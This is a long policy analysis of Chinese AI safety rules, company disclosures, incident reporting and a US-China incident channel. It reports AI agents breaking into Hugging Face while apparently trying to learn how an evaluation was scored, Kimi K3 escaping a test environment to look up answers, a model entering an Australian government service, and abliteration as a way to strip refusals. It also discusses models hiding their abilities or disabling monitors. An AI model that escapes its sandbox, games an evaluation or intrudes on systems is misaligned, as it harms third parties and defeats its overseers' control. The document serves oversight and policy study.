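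Zhang Hongshi made the most far-reaching proposals in a People's Daily essay on 1 December, calling for stricter testing, continuous monitoring and entry requirements for high-risk AI. Zhang also wants companies to assign safety duties to specific posts and hold emergency drills. These measures would bring AI rules closer to the Work Safety Law. But Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences and does not write the rules. The views of Zhuang Rongwen, who runs the CAC, matter more. In an article for the agency's magazine, Zhuang listed autonomous intrusion by AI agents among current risks.

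Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, suspects that Xi was mainly telling foreigners what they wanted to hear. Schneider compares the speech with Xi's defence of free trade at Davos in 2017, which China soon contradicted by putting economic pressure on several of its neighbours.

Coal mining suggests that China's leaders could also be sincere about safety and still change little for years. Mine deaths fell sharply only some years after Wen Jiabao's 2003 call for safety, once the government had backed it with caps on deaths, mine closures and inspectors. The government has called for AI safety too, and it has inspectors for content, but it has set no equivalent for AI of the limit on methane in mines.

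### A strong gate in front of the wrong hazard

The CAC can block an AI product before the public uses it, as China's regulators of new drugs and infant formula can. In this respect the AI rules already resemble China's better safety regimes more than its coal regime, in which inspectors usually arrive when the mine is already running.

The weakness is in what regulators check. When dairies tested milk for nitrogen, suppliers added melamine to raise the reading, and cities cleaned up rivers just upstream of the monitors. A developer that must prove its chatbot avoids forbidden subjects will work on that, and may have little time left for risks that officials don't check. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that Chinese policymakers and companies still concentrate on issues such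 as chip restrictions, filing, content and copyright.

The filing requirement also comes too late to address some dangers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any public launch. If a Chinese model did the same during internal testing, its developer would not yet have been required to file with the CAC.

### Could the CAC turn the gate toward frontier risk?

Hogue-Spears thinks it could do so quickly. The CAC already collects information on training data, algorithms and safety controls. It could add a section on hacking and autonomous capabilities, require a new review after major retraining, and attach conditions on who may use the model. These changes would need new standards but no new legal theory. The United States, by contrast, had to improvise in June 2026, using export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with exceptional hacking ability.

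The history of the rules supports this argument. The CAC adapted its algorithm register for generative AI within about 18 months. Framework 3.0 already contains a grading scheme and an appendix on managing agents, both of which the CAC could make compulsory.

There was little sign of such a check in the summer of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, in July without visible scrutiny, and the government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities, Aqib Zakaria writes in ChinaTalk's article on the subject. The article asks what Beijing will do when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos. Three of its contributors gave full sets of probabilities:

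| Contributor | Normal release with little intervention | Government and key firms get it first | The state keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |

On average they put the chance of a normal release at one in three. A fourth contributor, Irene Zhang, considers secrecy the most likely outcome, at 45%. Even the article's scenario for a normal release ends with a stricter licence that requires a check of later models for cyber capabilities, so the contributors mostly disagree about whether the check comes before or after the first dangerous model.

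Restricting a model does not necessarily make it safe, though. In the middle scenario, ministries and state companies use their early access to repair their own systems while the security ministry looks for weaknesses to exploit abroad. Regulators were already discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models in July, according to Reuters reporting that ChinaTalk cites. Such limits might protect a national advantage without reducing the risk of loss of control.

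The CAC would also need people who can tell whether a hacking test is any good, and hiring them may take years. After China's drug regulator ordered a recheck of trial data in 2015, it needed more than two years to hire reviewers and clear its backlog. Ottinger points out that nearly everyone with the expertise to brief the government on AI also has a stake in the industry.

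## What do Chinese AI companies do about dangerous capabilities?

Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results, and they publish most of them after launch. In the second half of 2026, however, several leading developers delayed a release, removed hacking material from a model's training or had outsiders test a model. China's binding rules do not require any of this, so each company decides what is worth doing.

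### Safety results for 31 of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The table's figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), except for the two middle rows, which are calculated from the others.

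| Published safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Test result for that model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result matched to that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

The researchers counted a result only if they could match it to a specific model, so a general statement that a company tests its products did not count. The 3.6% figure covers safety tests in general, so the share of releases with published results on hacking or weapons may be lower.

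The count covers only what companies disclosed, and they could have tested their models privately. At least some of the 813 models must have gone through the content tests that the CAC requires before a chatbot's launch. The total also includes many models that were never near the frontier, and a missing safety report matters much less for a small model than for a company's best one. Developers averaged about 95 releases each, or roughly 17 a year, and no company builds that many frontier models.

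*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* makes the stronger claim that Chinese companies neither tested for dangerous capabilities before release nor followed published safety policies. The lack of documents is good evidence that they had no published policies, but weaker evidence that they ran no tests.

Disclosure improved in late 2026. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card describing the abilities and risks of its Hy4 model. The card was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of severe risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside test of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.

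Outside tests are more convincing than a company's own, but less so when the company pays for them. Before the Tianjin and Xiangshui explosions, private consultants produced false reports about the companies that had hired them. An AI evaluator that depends on developers for its income has a similar conflict of interest, although other researchers can repeat its tests if the developer publishes the model's weights.

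### Which promises can outsiders check?

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, was the first Chinese developer to make an international promise about severe risks. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that signed agreed to publish a safety framework defining the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable and what they would do if they could not keep a model below it.

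Z.ai later told investors in its share prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed the commitments. But by the February 2025 deadline, it had given no evidence of carrying out any of their five main parts, according to a tracker cited in Inferential Gap's *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (2026).

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai, signed a domestic set of safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier risks. The commitments set no thresholds at which a company would have to stop.

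Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a much more specific framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Developers should strengthen safeguards when a model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning. If a model crosses a red line, they should not release it and may have to stop developing it. The laboratory has tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines, but companies don't have to follow them.

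Few developers seem to have adopted anything similar. As of June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table lists some promises and what outsiders can find out about each.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai in 2024: publish a safety framework | Whether it exists | None by June 2026 |
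| 17 companies in 2024: test models for safety | Only the results they publish | Few published |
| Z.ai in July 2026: spend around 10 billion yuan on interpretability | Accounts, hiring and research papers | Too early to tell |
| Z.ai in August 2026: test GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights | The delay, but not how good the tests were | Two-week delay |
| Moonshot in October 2026: limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | The released model, but not the unrestricted version | A lower score on Moonshot's own test |

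Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, announced the 10 billion yuan (about US$1.5 billion) of spending in a letter to staff after a volatile week for the company's shares. The letter was also meant for investors, so it is weaker evidence than actual spending will be. But a listed company would find it hard to hide that it had spent almost none of that sum.

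Chinese research on AI safety grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a Concordia AI database described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. So more people in China know how to test for dangerous capabilities, and companies will find it harder to argue that the tests are impractical.

### What British and American testers found

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the company released the weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in this area.

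In one test, the models had to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is that the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times.

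With one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so these scores don't compare safety. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. A hacker could therefore have got more help from K3 than from a more capable American model that refused. K3 drew further scrutiny in August after the UK institute found that it had escaped a test environment to look up answers online.

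China also has its own testers. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the British and American institutes. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, has started a round of safety evaluations for 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Such projects don't always last. An earlier ChinAI issue, *Abandoned?*, checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still active, though it acknowledged that it might have missed updates and that developers might be running the tests themselves.

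### How do the companies compare?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The table shows the overall scores and the grades in four of the six areas.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
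|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies all failed in risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing. Z.ai and Alibaba did much better on current harms, where they beat both Meta and xAI. That area relies largely on benchmarks of how models respond to harmful requests. One would expect this pattern from companies whose regulator tests chatbots' answers but not their hacking ability.

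The grades partly measure openness. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer its survey. Some indicators, such as whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice, also favor Western companies. The institute tried to compensate by giving the experts a guide to Chinese regulation.

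The gap in safety frameworks may also matter less than it seems, because American companies can change theirs. The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Still, a published framework lets outsiders notice when a company lowers its standards, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have never published one.

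### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

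Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Subscribers to its coding products got access immediately, security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and the weights were to come last. The company also used the model to find nearly 2,500 flaws in real software and set up a public list showing which of them it had disclosed. It offered to scan other people's open-source projects, which could help maintainers fix their software before attackers got the same tool.

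The plan's main weakness was that its best safeguards ran only on Z.ai's own computers, where separate software monitors the model's reasoning and blocks harmful requests. People who download the weights get only the model's trained tendency to refuse, and a technique called abliteration can remove most of that with fairly little computing power. Abliteration finds and suppresses the model's internal signal associated with refusing, without retraining.

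A good test of an open-weight model therefore has to include deliberately tampered-with versions. Inferential Gap notes that Z.ai did not say whether its tests would include them. The newsletter also criticised the fixed two-week period, since nobody could know in advance how long the tests and repairs would take. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking.

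### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

Moonshot went further in October 2026, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and simulated training tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

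| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its improvement over K3, and doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. This is a real sacrifice, because without the cuts the model would have beaten DeepSeek's rival model. But K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3, which could already break into a small, badly defended network.

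Cutting the hacking material probably cost Moonshot little business. Most paying customers want a model that writes software, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

Removing knowledge is also harder to undo than refusal training. Abliteration can stop a model from refusing to attack a network, but it can't teach the model techniques it never learned. Someone would have to train the model further on hacking data, which takes more skill and computing power than abliteration, though a well-funded group could do it.

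The principle behind the cuts is less reassuring, because it depends on what competitors release. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing open weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capabilities, according to InternetUA's summary of a Reuters report. DeepSeek's model was already available and scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro stayed below the limit at 81%. If a competitor released a model that scored 95%, Moonshot could release one that scored as high without breaking its own rule. Chinese cities that only tried to match their neighbours' mine safety had the same problem.

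### Can a company recall an open-weight model?

No company can reliably recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because each copy works without the developer's help and its owner can make more. When Mattel recalled toys in 2007, it could ask shops and parents to return them.

Suppose researchers discover a month after a model's release that it can plan attacks on hospital computers. If the model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can block the dangerous requests or shut the service down within hours. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a safer version and ask websites to delete the old one, but people who want to attack hospitals will keep their copies.

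*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published K3's weights under a restrictive licence. The licence may stop a competitor from selling the model, but it won't stop a criminal gang, because it only restrains users who obey it.

Size is a more practical obstacle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own such a system, but many can rent one, and smaller models often catch up with larger ones within a year or so.

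Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because developers can't fix an open model after release. A fixed release date leaves little time to act on the results, as K3 shows. The British and American institutes published their findings on its safeguards on 23 July 2026, four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, and the company kept to that date.

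Open weights do have one safety advantage, because outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission. The developer cannot prevent an examination the way a mine owner can by hiding a coal face behind a false door. Thorbecke reports that researchers at a Shanghai lab linked to Fudan University examined five of the leading open models and saw early signs of the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

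Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. This lets the company withdraw the model later, but also lets it charge for access, so it is hard to know how much safety influenced the decision.

### What pushes companies towards caution?

**Foreign customers** have less influence on Chinese AI companies than they had on toy factories, and they sometimes discourage strict safeguards. Hugging Face, for example, preferred GLM-5.2 to stricter American models when it investigated the July 2026 break-in. A Chinese developer could lose such customers if its models became known for refusing too many requests. American sanctions also reduce contact with Western organisations. The United States put Z.ai on an export blacklist in 2025, and Inferential Gap expects this to make those organisations warier of working with the company on safety.

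Foreign laws may have more effect than customers do. The Future of Life Institute found that five American companies published or expanded their safety frameworks as deadlines under American and European laws approached. The three Chinese companies in its index had not done so, which suggests they expected less trouble from those laws or had less business to lose.

**Stock listings** give companies more money for safety and more to lose from a scandal, but investors also want growth. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and later raised about US$4 billion more by selling new shares. Its shares fell by nearly 4% on the day it announced GLM-5.3 and the delay. eWeek quotes an analyst who was worried about the cost of running AI agents and called the company's finances "completely unsustainable". A company in that position may still find it hard to postpone its next product for long.

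**State priorities** conflict. Beijing's city government promoted K3 as a local achievement in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. In October, however, the national government proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. If officials treat publishing weights as an export, developers would have a strong reason to weaken their open models' hacking skills.

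That proposal came out about a week before K3.1 Pro, too late to have affected how Moonshot trained the model. The company may have heard about it earlier through informal contacts with regulators. Scrutiny of K3 over the summer or honest concern about misuse could also have led to the cuts.

**Scarce computing power** is a poor excuse for skipping safety tests. China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and American export controls make the best ones hard to get. But the British and American testers let K3 process at most 100 million tokens, or small pieces of text, in each attempt on the simulated network, so ten attempts used at most a billion. Developers train frontier models on trillions. The shortage better explains a lack of work that needs more computing power, such as interpretability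 research.

**Competition** is probably the biggest deterrent to long tests. Z.ai likely releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. A Chinese developer that waited three months would lose much of its advantage over domestic rivals and fall further behind the Americans. ChinaTalk reports that in June Tang predicted China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, which would be hard to do with long delays before release.

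Competition has also made open weights hard to give up, because a developer that now closes its best model risks losing users to competitors whose models are still open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that open weights became central to Chinese AI as companies hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, many by building on Meta's open Llama model.

But companies can also copy each other's precautions. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, Inferential Gap predicted that other Chinese labs would face pressure to do something similar. Moonshot announced its cuts ten weeks later. A shared rule would make this easier, because a developer that tests for three months loses much less if its competitors have to wait too.

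## Would a serious AI incident in China be reported?

An AI incident that did obvious damage in China would probably reach the central government within days, because the cybersecurity rules require quick reports and the victims would notice. If a model escaped its developer's control without breaking anything, no binding rule would clearly require the developer to tell anyone. In either case, the public and foreign governments would be less likely than the central government to hear about it.

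### Who has to report what?

The CAC's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025, set the tightest deadlines. They apply to almost any organisation that runs a computer network, including AI companies. The measures use the same four grade names as the rules for work accidents, and an incident qualifies for a grade by meeting any one of several criteria. The table shows two of these criteria.

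| Grade | People whose personal data leaks | Direct loss (million yuan) | Report due within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Under 1 million | Under 5 | No |
| Larger | 1 million or more | 5 or more | Yes |
| Major | 10 million or more | 20 or more | Yes, and it goes on to Beijing |
| Especially major | 100 million or more | 100 or more | Yes, and it goes on to Beijing |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to report an incident to their industry's regulator and the police. Most other companies have four hours to report to the CAC's provincial office, which then has one hour to report a major incident to Beijing. The central government should hear of a major AI incident within five hours.

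The company has to grade the incident itself, possibly before it knows what a model has copied or damaged. It can grade the incident "general" and not report it. But the measures give companies some reason to be honest. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none, while one that hides an incident with grave consequences faces a heavier penalty.

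AI developers also have reporting duties. Under the 2023 generative AI measures, a provider that finds illegal content in its chatbot's output must fix the problem and report it. It must also report people who use the service for illegal activities.

The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). This tells officials to watch for such incidents, but it doesn't set a threshold at which a developer has to report one. In September 2025 TC260 published more detailed emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. They cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, but companies don't have to follow them.

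### Which AI incidents fall outside the rules?

The cybersecurity measures define an incident by the harm it does to networks, data or the people who depend on them. Many of the warning signs AI researchers most want to hear about cause no such harm. The table gives the most likely reading of the binding rules.

| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| A public chatbot produces illegal content | Yes |
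| A model leaks the personal data of two million people | Yes, within four hours |
| A model enters another company's computers but takes and breaks nothing | Probably not |
| A model disables a monitoring program inside the laboratory | No |
| A model hides its abilities during a test | No |
| A test shows that a model could help someone build a weapon | No |
| A stranger uses a downloaded open-weight model in an attack | No, though the victim may have to |

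A separate rule gives makers of network products two days to report security flaws in them to the industry ministry. The ministry might therefore learn about a flaw without learning that an AI model had found it.

China's deadlines are shorter than those abroad, but some foreign rules cover more AI dangers. Zhang and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt. This rule applies if the deception happens outside a test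 designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and developers normally have 15 days to report it.

### What would the 2025 paper change?

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang et al., November 2025, revised June 2026) finds that China has the means to respond to AI emergencies but has mostly directed them at harmful content and ordinary security problems, as in the filing tests.

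The paper's main proposal is to require every frontier developer to adopt a "frontier safety policy", a safety framework like the one Z.ai promised in Seoul. The CAC would approve a chatbot only if the developer had such a policy and the model had passed dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers could use the tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory has built.

The paper fits these proposals into the four phases of China's emergency law:

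| Phase | What the paper suggests |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safety policies, shared tests, and direct lines between developers and the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests, and data centres that watch for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Reports to regulators, and limits on public and internal use of the model |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't assign blame, and regular emergency drills |

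Zhang and colleagues focus mostly on the first two phases, and compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They say much less about who would have to report an incident and how soon.

Tying the policy to the CAC's approval would still leave out models that a laboratory uses only internally. A law could cover them, and the paper suggests putting the requirement into future AI legislation.

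Investigating incidents without assigning blame would be the hardest change for China to make. Engineers who have seen the authorities punish people after industrial accidents may not believe a promise that an AI inquiry will be different. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies that audit themselves may report too little.

### An unauthorised connection, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a private AI laboratory in Hangzhou notices that an unreleased model has accessed an outside network without permission. The engineer cuts the connection. Nothing seems broken, and nobody outside the laboratory has complained.

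The engineer who could report an incident may have set up the system that failed, and the team is due to launch the model in two weeks. Saying nothing protects both the engineer and the launch. A colleague could discover the incident by reading the logs. But nobody has died, so unlike in the Jingcheng mining case, there are no relatives to go to the police.

**The company** hears on Saturday. If it reports the event, the CAC might delay the launch, customers might leave and its investors might panic. It can also reason, probably correctly, that the rules don't require a report. But the owner of a computer that the model reached, or an employee who moves to a competitor, could expose the event. And if the company is listed in Hong Kong, it must disclose inside information that is likely to move its share price.

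**The city** has no formal role in reporting, since the company would report to the CAC's office for Zhejiang province. City officials may still hear about the incident informally. If they have promoted or invested in the company, they have a reason to keep quiet, much as officials do in counties that benefit from coal mines. The provincial office or the police could still find out without them. In Beijing and Shanghai, which rank as provinces, the city's own office receives the report, so one fewer outside body checks local officials.

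The CAC in Beijing wants to know about the event but has reasons to keep it from the public. It may have approved the company's previous chatbot, and disclosure could bring new American sanctions. It can also have online posts about the event removed. Other ministries with their own sources could tell the leadership, and a foreign victim could make it public.

Chinese agencies do publicise some AI dangers. Zhang and colleagues describe a March 2026 warning from the national computer emergency team that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, might misunderstand an instruction and delete users' emails and business data. But OpenClaw came from a foreign developer, so the warning did not embarrass any Chinese laboratory.

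Foreign governments may learn of the incident only if the model reached a computer in their country. They might keep quiet too, because announcing it could reveal how their intelligence agencies found out.

Several people therefore have to choose to pass the news on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each does so 80% of the time. Beijing hears only if the engineer, the company and the provincial office all report the incident, which happens 51% of the time. If the CAC must then tell the leadership, and the leadership must decide to tell Washington, Washington hears 33% of the time. An independent victim with a 50% chance of alerting Beijing would raise Beijing's chance of knowing from 51% to 76%. In reality the choices affect each other, since an engineer who expects the company to suppress a report is less likely to write one.

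### After the Hugging Face break-in

In the American case of July 2026, the victim was an outside company, Hugging Face, which analysed the intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI therefore couldn't count on keeping the incident secret, and about a week later it announced what its agents had done.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

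A similar break-in between two Chinese companies would probably reach the CAC, because the victim would have little reason to protect the attacker. The public would be less likely to hear about it, since the CAC could ask both companies to keep quiet. An outside group might help investigate, but it would probably need official permission to publish its findings. If a Chinese model broke into a foreign company, the case would be much more like the American one.

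The lawsuit also shows that disclosure can be expensive in the United States. According to Zhang and colleagues, the highest civil penalty under California's AI safety law is one million dollars, which is trivial for a leading developer. A company that expects a large lawsuit if it discloses a failure may prefer to risk the fine for not reporting it, just as hiding a death can be cheaper for a profitable Chinese mine than reporting it. OpenAI's openness is therefore weak evidence that an American company would report a failure that harmed no one outside the company.

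### The US-China channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Less than a week later, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

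On 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later there was still no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

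Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI security risks, according to Xinhua's account, which does not mention the incident channel (People's Daily Online, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump said that day that the United States opposed global AI regulation. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That principle is useful, but it doesn't cover when a laboratory accident should trigger an alert.

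The two bureaucracies may also struggle to use the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the CAC was only a supporting agency in an earlier round of AI talks. The CAC is the agency most likely to hear of an incident, but it may not be the one that talks to the Americans.

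In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, partly modelled on the two countries' military maritime talks. Those talks show that such contacts can last for decades but can also stop when they are most needed. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

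### What if Beijing doesn't know?

Beijing can't use the channel to warn Washington about an incident that a Chinese company has hidden from it, and the channel could even make matters worse. For example, if a Chinese model entered an American power company's computers and Washington asked about it, Beijing might unknowingly give a false denial that any Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model. If investigators then traced the intrusion to a laboratory in Hangzhou, Washington might conclude that Beijing had lied or that the intrusion was a deliberate attack. EconoTimes cites a similar worry from Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

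But Washington could also tell Beijing that a Chinese model has been found somewhere it shouldn't be. Nothing in the September announcements prevents this, although Bessent describes a system in which each government reports on its own models. China's central government has learned of a domestic scandal from abroad before, when New Zealand alerted it to Sanlu's contaminated milk.

Foreign victims could realistically raise such alerts. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If a Chinese model did the same, Australian officials might notice before Chinese officials did.

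A U.S.-China channel in routine use would help more than an emergency line that goes unused for years. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026) recommends regular exchanges of technical information between emergencies, without enforceable commitments. If Chinese officials had to bring information to each meeting, they would have a reason to ask their laboratories about small failures beforehand. The laboratories would be more likely to answer truthfully if they could report a harmless escape without being punished, which China's rules don't yet guarantee.
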